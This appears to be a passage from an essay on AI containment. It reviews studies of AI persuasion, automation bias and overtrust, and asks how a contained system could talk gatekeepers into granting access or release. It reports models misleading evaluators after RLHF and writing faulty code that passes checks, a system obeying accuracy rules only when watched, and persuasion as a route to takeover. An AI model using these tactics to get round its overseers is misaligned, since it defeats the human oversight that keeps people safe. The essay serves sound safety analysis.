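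If the result does carry over, the AI-box games made the gatekeeper's job look easier in one respect than it would be with a real system. Those gatekeepers knew they were arguing with a person, and may have resisted more strongly because of it.

### Two weaknesses in different people

Some gatekeepers sympathize with an AI because they think it may have a mind. Others stop arguing with it, and so resist it less, because they think it has no mind worth arguing with. Teaching gatekeepers that the system is only a program might protect the first group but leave the second more exposed.

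Sympathy is the larger risk for people who spend a long time with one system and have some power over what happens to it, such as researchers who test an unreleased model every day for months. Members of the public with AI companions can also develop this sympathy, though few of them control anything important. Technical knowledge does not always prevent it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, declared one of the company's language models sentient. The decisions most at risk are those that seem to affect the system's welfare, such as whether to switch it off, erase it or let it out of containment.

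Practical engineers who think of the system as a tool and have no feelings about it are more likely to have lowered resistance to its arguments. Suppose the administrator at the billing company initially opposes a standing connection, and the system replies with a reasonable-looking case for it. The administrator would keep raising objections with a colleague, but may see no point in raising doubts with a tool. They may then approve the connection because they find nothing obviously wrong with the case.

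A release committee is less exposed to both, as long as its members read test results and do not talk to the model. Members also argue with one another, so somebody is likely to voice the objections that a lone engineer would keep to themselves. But committee members at an AI company probably use its models in their other work, and after a few months some of them may come to the meeting already thinking of the model as a friend.

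## Changing beliefs in conversation

People who argue less with a chatbot should be easier for it to persuade. Researchers have measured how much a conversation with an AI system changes people's beliefs. Most of their experiments concern political opinions, which are very different from an administrator's decision about a network connection. But the experiments provide the best available estimates of this influence's strength, and a few reproduce part of a gatekeeper's situation.

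### How a persuasion experiment works

A participant first rates their agreement with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchange messages for several minutes with an AI system that the researchers have told to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. The researchers randomly assign other participants to a control group, which typically chats with an AI about something unrelated.

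The control group matters because answers also change for reasons other than persuasion. People who give an extreme rating the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, and just thinking about a subject can shift an opinion. Suppose average agreement starts at 40 in both groups, then rises to 54 among people who heard the argument and to 41 in the control group. The argument's effect is 13 percentage points, because one point of the 14-point rise would have happened without it.

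*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving lukewarm about it but still preferring white wine.

However, very different patterns can produce the same average. A 10-point effect could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 points and the rest did not move. A gatekeeper has to answer yes or no, so a small shift matters only if they were already close to approving, while a 50-point shift could turn a firm refusal into consent.

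### Persuading with facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, suggests that AI systems persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults, and gave each model one of eight strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points on average, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Telling models to appeal to the person's own moral values worked less well than the basic instruction.

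The researchers then counted the checkable claims in these conversations. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The instructions and training methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Telling a model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. Babcock and colleagues had suggested keeping personal details about researchers from a contained system, but this result implies that withholding them would do little to protect the researchers from persuasion by argument. However, the models were given only people's opinions and basic facts such as age and political party, so the experiment did not test what a system could do with details of someone's private worries.

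Training a small open model to pick its most persuasive replies raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a much larger commercial model. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a small system is a weak persuader.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

These results don't show whether AI systems persuade better than people do, and early comparisons suggested that they don't. A 2023 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) by Huang and Wang found AI no more persuasive than human communicators on average. In 2025, Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis of seven studies also found no significant difference (cited in Linch 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*). But results varied widely among those seven studies, mostly because of differences in the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single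 message (Tadepalli 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). An average over older models and one-off messages is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a current model is in live conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares newer models with much better human opponents. Its four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, held between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers told them to use the fact-heavy strategy.

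The human persuaders came from five groups. The first was a random sample of the public, and the second was the best performers from a tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change others' minds. The third was a group of debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned after coaching as the fourth group. The fifth was a team of professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

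| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was, on average, more persuasive than even the best human. The researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and the largest, achieved by a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

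In two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, saw how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and looked up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could easily be chance. The gap between them and the AI, measured within the same experiment each time, narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1.

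The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation, down from 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well.

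The researchers conclude that AI's advantage comes mainly from how much information it can deliver, which seems the most likely explanation. But they changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more, and slowing a conversation also gives people time to think of objections. Some participants may also have argued back harder because they took the slower AI for a person. Tomaino found that people argue less when they believe their partner is an AI, and participants in this experiment, who were not told what they were talking to, rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human-like.

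Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A gatekeeper in an ordinary conversation with a fast model would face dozens of claims in 15 minutes and could hardly check them all.

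The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity over seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

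Linch objects that a decision about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about ordinary donations. That is fair, and it applies more strongly to a decision that could get someone fired. But the experiment does rule out one doubt about attitude studies, that people only move a slider to please the researchers.

Most of the persuasion wore off within months. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months after the attitude experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This decline is reassuring about public opinion but less so about containment, because a gatekeeper who approves a request at the end of a conversation acts while the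 effect is strongest.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

If people could recognise good arguments, an AI system arguing for something true should persuade them more than one arguing for something false. A gatekeeper would then have some natural protection against a system making an unjustified request.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. A language model then argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false, so the model that argued against them usually argued for the correct conclusion. In three of the four experiments, the researchers let the models invent evidence. The table gives the average change in belief for the models that mostly followed their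 instructions.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as the public used it | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the model was on average about as persuasive when it argued for the false side as when it argued for the true side. In the first experiment, participants rated the model that misled them as more informative and less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. However, large changes in belief were more common in that experiment when the model argued for the truth, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

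Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left its ability to argue against them almost unchanged. Costello and colleagues recruited the groups for these experiments separately, so the comparison is not randomised, but the difference is large. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory but didn't, often arguing against it instead as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model still raised belief, by a little under two-thirds as much as it did without the accuracy instruction.

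It did this mostly with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would have weakened them. In the experiments that allowed lying, conversations with mostly accurate claims also moved people towards the theory. In the final experiment, about 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims for a theory were false, compared with more than 80% for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, yet it persuaded people at least as well as they did. A gatekeeper could therefore confirm that every fact in a system's request is correct and still reach the wrong conclusion.

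An accuracy instruction also works only if the model follows it, which matters particularly for containment. A system with bad aims might ignore the instruction or obey it only when somebody is checking. Training may be more dependable. GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the final experiment, complied only about a fifth of the time when the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory. It usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. But this shows only that the model resisted a user's request to mislead people, and such a model could still mislead people in pursuit of an aim of its own.

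The false beliefs were easy to correct. In the first experiment, a second AI conversation that rebutted the specific falsehoods lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. A correction like this would help a gatekeeper only if it came before the approval.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen topic with a system meant only to persuade them. Hardly anyone uses a chatbot that way. If persuasion depends on getting people into such conversations, the results could greatly exaggerate how much AI systems change people's beliefs in ordinary life.

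Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with a chatbot platform they built. They had 3,160 registered voters in three US states use it for everyday tasks, such as planning trips, for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, they gave some participants a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their views on universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants kept the ordinary version. At the end, some of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

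Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), and one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated one question as a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The researchers had picked basic income because it is relevant to jobs, money and the economy, and they expected nearly everyone to encounter the argument. But after five weeks, only a third of the people whose chatbot had the hidden instruction had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, and the share rose to 60% by the end. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations.

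But even those who encountered the argument barely changed their minds. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for them, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings to raise the argument encountered it more than twice as often as those with the fewest openings, yet they were no more persuaded. The hidden arguments were also short, typically 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open one. That leaves little room for the many facts that seem to make AI persuasive.

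Participants who received the hidden persuasion were slightly more likely to think that the platform was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would probably have a larger effect but would also be easier to catch.

This careful experiment makes it hard to believe that current chatbots are quietly changing people's politics on a large scale. But it doesn't undermine the laboratory results, because the open conversation had a large effect on people from the same sample, even though they rated the chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them. This effect is also a useful outside check on those results, since the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took part in the comparison with debaters and much of the other large-scale work.

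### Looking for persuasion outside experiments

Several commentators had already pointed to the same gap. Tadepalli argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency had persuasive technology better than any human expert, its effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. Tadepalli's explanation, given in the essay's subtitle, is that AIs can out-debate people but can't make them listen.

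Simon also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48–75, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. The saving is modest, even though a language model is much cheaper than human labour, because the estimate includes the cost of reaching voters.

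Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, rates current AI as more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional. This rating is lower than the experiments suggest, partly because Linch defines persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships and influencing whole populations, and partly because Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion there seems to be in the world.

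Linch describes one case from outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts appear to have changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's human users. They also lied freely about who they were, in one case posing as a rape victim. The study was unethical, and the researchers abandoned it after an outcry. Its result fits the explanation about attention well, because people on that forum have already agreed to read arguments against their views.

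The missing evidence is more reassuring about some dangers than others. Swinging an election means reaching millions of people, and somebody would probably notice. A breach of containment could involve a single gatekeeper, and a company that discovered one might not publish it. People can also doubt that AI persuasion has much effect now and still worry about its later effects. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI's ability to influence people could soon far exceed that of the best humans, and that this ability is key to many of the earliest ways an AI might take control.

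### When listening is part of the job

A gatekeeper can't avoid the conversation. The engineer at the billing company has to read the system's messages to do the job, and a request for access raises the subject on which the system would try to persuade them. Participants in the eight-week experiment were protected because openings for persuasion were scarce, but this would protect a gatekeeper very little.

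A system that openly argues for a network connection resembles the chatbot in that experiment's single conversation. One that drops occasional remarks into unrelated work, so that the connection seems natural when somebody proposes it, resembles the hidden version. On this evidence, the open argument is more dangerous. The comparison is not exact, because a passing remark about basic income doesn't steer a decision the person is making at that moment. Experiments with hidden-goal assistants come closer, because these assistants appear to help people with a choice while following instructions to push them towards a particular option.

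Gatekeepers also differ from ordinary study participants in ways that could protect them. They may have been warned, know the subject well and have resolved to be strict. The AI would have to persuade them to act, which is harder than persuading someone to move a slider on a survey.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a short notice before a political conversation with an AI. The notice explained that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that such models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the notice reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In one experiment, also telling some participants which side the AI would take gave no detectable extra protection.

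The true benefit of a warning may be somewhat larger. These experiments had no group without a persuasive conversation, and the AI nearly always argued against the participant's starting position. Some of the change in participants' answers was therefore probably the usual drift of extreme answers towards the middle, which no warning could prevent.

The warning still left about half of the 13-point effect, or 6 to 7 points, even though participants had read it just before the conversation. A gatekeeper may have had much better training, but months earlier. Orchinik and Rand also point out that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs, which matters here because a request for access is largely about facts.

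The evidence on expertise is thinner. In the comparison with debaters, the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. This suggests that knowledge helps a little, but the lead doesn't show how far knowledgeable people's beliefs moved. Costello and colleagues found that people who used AI often were harder to persuade, more educated people were slightly harder to persuade, and people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. A gatekeeper at an AI company is likely to be educated and to use AI constantly, but may also trust it. Even among the quarter of participants who were hardest to persuade, beliefs ended up about 17 points apart depending on which side the AI took. These participants were members of the public talking about conspiracy theories, and nobody has run the same kind of experiment on security engineers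 with requests in their own field.

Commitment is the least tested factor. In the comparison with debaters, many participants initially opposed the AI's position and nearly half of them changed sides, but having an opinion about a policy is different from having a duty to refuse something. Costello and colleagues deliberately chose theories that people were unsure about. Only the AI-box games have tested people who had firmly resolved to say no, and the persuaders in those games were human.

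The evidence on action is much better, and it makes the attitude experiments harder to apply. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, which had different participants and instructions.

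The researchers found no correlation in either experiment between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it got. They compared only 15 versions in the first experiment and 8 in the second, so they could have missed a moderate one. The fact-heavy strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16 percentage points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

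This is a problem for anyone choosing gatekeepers by how firmly they hold their opinions, because a persuasive system may not need to change a gatekeeper's mind. An administrator may already think the standing connection is a reasonable idea, but not have got round to approving it or feel vaguely that it should wait. They are in much the same position as a supporter who has not signed yet, and the AI only has to get them to act.

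Other evidence suggests that people whose beliefs have changed may still hold back from acts that could embarrass them, such as posting in public. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they were to share it. When models argued against a theory, the posts changed a great deal, and the share of participants willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When models argued for a theory, they raised belief about as much as the others lowered it, but the share willing to post in favour rose by at most 9 points.

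An approval recorded under the gatekeeper's name is like a public post in that colleagues will see it. If the same caution applies, a gatekeeper could come to half-believe a bad argument and still refuse to sign off on it. The comparison fails if the approval looks routine, because nobody expects to be embarrassed by a routine decision. The acts in these experiments also all had low stakes, whether they involved a petition, part of a pound or a post that nobody published. No one has measured how people behave when a mistaken approval could do serious harm.

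## Deferring to a machine's judgement

In the persuasion experiments, the AI systems had instructions to change somebody's mind. A gatekeeper can also approve a bad request by taking the system's word for it, even when the system has no such aim and offers no argument. Psychologists studied this tendency, called automation bias, in pilots and control-room staff long before capable chatbots existed. The European Union's AI Act now names it as something human overseers should keep in mind.

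### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the automation did not flag.

Suppose the billing company's system marks a command as safe, and the engineer approves it although it plainly names the wrong server. This is an error of commission, and reading the command would have prevented it. On another day, the system lists three risky files in a proposed repair. The engineer checks those three, finds them sound, and never opens a fourth file that contains the real fault. This error of omission is harder to prevent, because the engineer would have had to check files the system hadn't flagged. Sending people only the actions a classifier has blocked, as Claude Code's automatic mode does, spares them much routine approval but depends heavily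 on the classifier's flags.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both errors and on the related problem of complacency, in which people stop monitoring an automated system closely. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and it affected teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevented it.

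This suggests that a laboratory may not be able to solve the problem with a few well-trained gatekeepers. But the review is from 2010 and covers training tried by then, mostly with decision aids much simpler than a language model, so it doesn't rule out that other training could work.

### Why checking gets worse as systems get better

People often miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images, like those from a baggage scanner, for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see, but people who hardly ever find anything stop looking sooner. People who review the output of an AI system that seldom makes mistakes are in the same position.

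Workload matters because checking competes with a person's other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks draw attention away from the automated one. Attention is also central to their explanation of automation bias. A reviewer who knows that the system makes mistakes may therefore look straight at one and not take it in.

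People also have good reason to check a system less when it has a good record, since an engineer who spends ten minutes confirming a reliable system's request usually finds nothing wrong. In a 1993 flight-simulation experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people caught fewer failures of an automated monitor when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

These causes also reinforce one another. Once a system has proved reliable, its users tend to give it more work and supervise more of that work at once, like the Anthropic engineer with three or four sessions running. Errors are then rarer, and each gets a smaller share of the user's attention.

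### Following a robot that had already failed

If good performance builds too much trust, a visible failure ought to reduce it. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a robot, artificial smoke and a fire alarm.

The experiment had 42 volunteers, most of them college students, who did not know its real purpose. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each of them to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. The researchers then closed the conference room door and filled the hallway with smoke. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the signed doorway they had entered through.

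Robinette expected that people who had seen the robot fail would ignore it. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, all of the volunteers followed its directions, however badly it had performed earlier. They began to question it only in versions of the experiment where it made an obvious error during the emergency, and some still followed its directions towards a dark room whose entrance was blocked by furniture.

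Following the robot in the main version may have been reasonable. Smoke filled the way the volunteers had come, and a machine built for emergencies was directing them to another exit. A robot that got lost on the way to a meeting room could still be right about the exits. The dark-room version is better evidence of overtrust because the volunteers could see that the advice was bad.

Later experiments also make the result look less universal. Alan Wagner, who worked on the original study, describes a virtual version in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021). A robot offered to lead participants to an exit on the right, and some also saw a crowd running to the left.

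| What participants had seen | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% |
| An earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% |
| No earlier mistake, a crowd going the other way | 45% |
| An earlier mistake and a crowd going the other way | under 12% |

The robot's mistake deterred relatively few people from following it, and the crowd deterred more. The two together almost eliminated its influence. When robots only pointed the way instead of leading, just 27% of people followed their directions, even in the most favourable condition.

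Participants in the virtual version were not exposed to real smoke, and Wagner says that attempts to confirm such simulations with physical robots have given mixed results. Few gatekeepers' decisions resemble a fire. The closest case is probably an outage, when customers are waiting, the system proposes a fix that needs wider access, and the administrator has minutes to decide.

### A second opinion on whether to kill

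*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation of drone warfare to study decisions in which a mistake would kill somebody else, whereas evacuees have their own safety at stake.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot gave its own opinion, and the participants chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that errors could mean the death of children. The robot described itself as fallible and said that the decision was theirs. Its opinion was random and agreed with the participants' first choice half the time.

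In the first experiment, the 135 participants changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and changed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9%. When it agreed, they kept their answer 98.8% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8%, not much better than chance.

They still used some judgement, giving up an estimated 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. This estimate assumes that their first answers were as accurate before a disagreement as in general. People who held out had also been more confident at the start, at 66 on a 100-point scale compared with 49 for those who gave in. Those who gave in were no more confident afterwards, so they followed the robot without being convinced by it.

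It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. A second experiment, with 423 people, varied how human the robot looked, and people trusted the most humanlike version only modestly more. People who thought the robot was intelligent were more likely to give in. Similarly, Colombatto and colleagues found that people took more advice from ChatGPT if they thought it was intelligent, but not if they thought it was conscious.

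Participants could not check their judgements, because the symbol had disappeared and nobody told them whether they had been right. But a gatekeeper can usually reread the request, look at the logs or ask for more evidence. The result therefore applies best to decisions where the reviewer has only an impression to weigh against the system's answer, for example when an engineer has a vague feeling that a long program does something odd.

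### Four wrong answers in a row

Holbrook's participants had no chance to learn that the robot was useless. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people would stop deferring to an adviser that was always wrong.

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. On the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it persuaded them.

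In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, 95% adopted the answer of an assistant that had always been right, and 61% adopted the answer of one that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, participants did not learn the correct answers, and 90% adopted the answer of the assistant that had been right four times, compared with 89% for the one that had been wrong four times.

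The third experiment is closer to a gatekeeper's situation. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students either to see the correct answer after each question or not to see it. On the last question, which each student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, the assistant always endorsed the wrong answer. Half of the students had no conversation with the assistant and only received a message stating that this answer was correct. Because the message gave no reasons, that version tests deference almost by itself.

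| How the assistant gave its advice | Gave in to an assistant that had been right | Gave in to one that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| Bare statement, correct answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| Bare statement, correct answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

The 38% and 48% are not reliably different. By chance, about 3% of people this confident would have switched. So between one in six and one in five people dropped a correct answer they had felt nearly certain of, without hearing any argument or any confirmation that the assistant knew the subject. A conversation more than doubled that share.

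Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. This fits most of their data, but the top row of the table suggests an exception. After people had seen an assistant proved right four times, it persuaded 67% of them of a falsehood, compared with 38% when nobody confirmed its record. Seeing a perfect record confirmed seems to have increased people's trust, making them more likely to believe the false fifth answer.

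Noticing the assistant's errors did little to protect people. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong assistant at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most still followed it on the last question. In the experiments without feedback, people often resisted false answers to questions they felt sure about, then trusted the same assistant just as much on the next question. They seem to have decided they were right that time without concluding that the assistant was unreliable. An administrator's statement that they don't trust a system is therefore poor evidence of how they will respond to its requests.

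In a fourth experiment, adults recruited online adopted an AI adviser's answer in 83% of conversations and a human adviser's in 65%. A good record also helped the AI much more than the humans. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers often undermined a correct answer by explaining it badly.

Participants who claimed more knowledge of physics, logic or probability answered more accurately but were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but the effect was small. A company choosing gatekeepers might still learn more from how candidates handle a tedious argument than from their qualifications. Attitudes to AI may also matter. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a study in which people with a positive view of AI appeared more likely to be misled by it.

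The participants had little at stake because nobody paid them for correct answers, and they had all five conversations in one sitting. An engineer has stronger reasons to be careful and may learn a system's weaknesses over months, but only if somebody finds its mistakes and tells the engineer about them. An engineer who approves an action gets no such correction unless something visibly breaks, and a connection that exposes another machine can work normally for a year.

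### What explanations add

Developers often propose that a system should explain its recommendations, so that a person can judge the reasoning as well as the answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this improves decisions. The 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw the facts of the case and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group got no explanation, and the others got one in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of the 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

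The researchers had registered three hypotheses in advance. Accuracy hardly differed between the groups, although they had expected persuasive explanations to make decisions less accurate. They also found no good evidence for their prediction that persuasive explanations would weaken the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. They were partly right that people would follow the AI more as its explanations became more persuasive. People followed it more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The mildly persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and the extreme style added little, perhaps because it put readers off.

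Agreeing more often with an AI that is right 70% of the time should have raised accuracy a little, but it didn't. An unplanned analysis suggests why. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was correct than when it was wrong, so they could partly tell the two apart. Explanations made both correct and wrong predictions sound reasonable, and people who saw them followed wrong predictions more often, with an increase at least as large as for correct ones.

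These explanations were GPT-4o's reasons for its own prediction and were not intended to deceive. The plainest style increased agreement the most. This weakens any safeguard that consists of having the system justify its requests. An administrator who reads two neat paragraphs about why the billing software needs a connection may mistake reading the explanation for checking the request.

### People who review an AI's work

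The best current figures on real approvals come from coding agents. Users of Claude Code accept more than 90% of its permission prompts, but that rate alone doesn't show how many harmful prompts they accept. If 1 in 200 prompts is harmful, the prompts they refuse could include all of the harmful ones or none.

People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, reports that new users let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with long experience. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to stop approving each step and instead monitor the work, stepping in when it goes wrong.

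That is a sensible way to write software, since someone who interrupts the agent can usually undo a bad change. It suits containment less well, because a single action can leak data, and intervening afterwards is too late. The figures also compare different people, and those who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions probably trusted it more to begin with.

Reviewing finished work is also difficult because developers train models partly on what reviewers approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. They gave people only a few minutes to judge each answer, which was either a response to a question about a long text or a computer program. Evaluators approved more of the model's answers after RLHF than before,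 but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions on texts and 18 for the programs.

The model learned to mislead evaluators without being told to, because training rewarded it for their approval and being convincing was sometimes easier than being right. In programming, the trained model wrote faulty code that was harder to read and still passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

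The models in that experiment were small and are now old, and the evaluators were in a hurry. In more recent experiments, researchers told the model what to argue. Jones and colleagues had to replace GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 partway through their work, and the newer model flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, down from 40%. But when it defended a false answer, it made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, up from 66%, and it never abandoned its position. The older model had given up in nearly 5% of such conversations. A reviewer who relies on questioning a model until it gives up a false answer therefore had some chance with the older model and less with the newer one. The participants and some details of the experiment also changed, and the comparison doesn't show how either model behaves without such instructions.

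### When deference is reasonable

People who follow a system that is nearly always right will usually do better than people who trust their own judgement. This is a serious objection to much of this research, which treats deference as a weakness.

A reviewer can be wrong in most of their disagreements with a more accurate system. Suppose a system is right about 99.5% of requests, and a competent reviewer working alone would be right about 95%. If their mistakes are unrelated, then in 10,000 requests the reviewer will disagree with the system about 498 times when it is right and about 48 times when it is wrong. The system is therefore right in about ten of every eleven disagreements. A reviewer who always insisted on their own view would make the results worse, so one who understood the odds would nearly always defer to the system.

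Even Holbrook's participants were being reasonable when they changed answers they felt unsure about. They knew they were often guessing, and had no reason to think the robot's answers were random. If they assumed the robot was about as good at the task as they were, then when the two answers differed, each was equally likely to be right.

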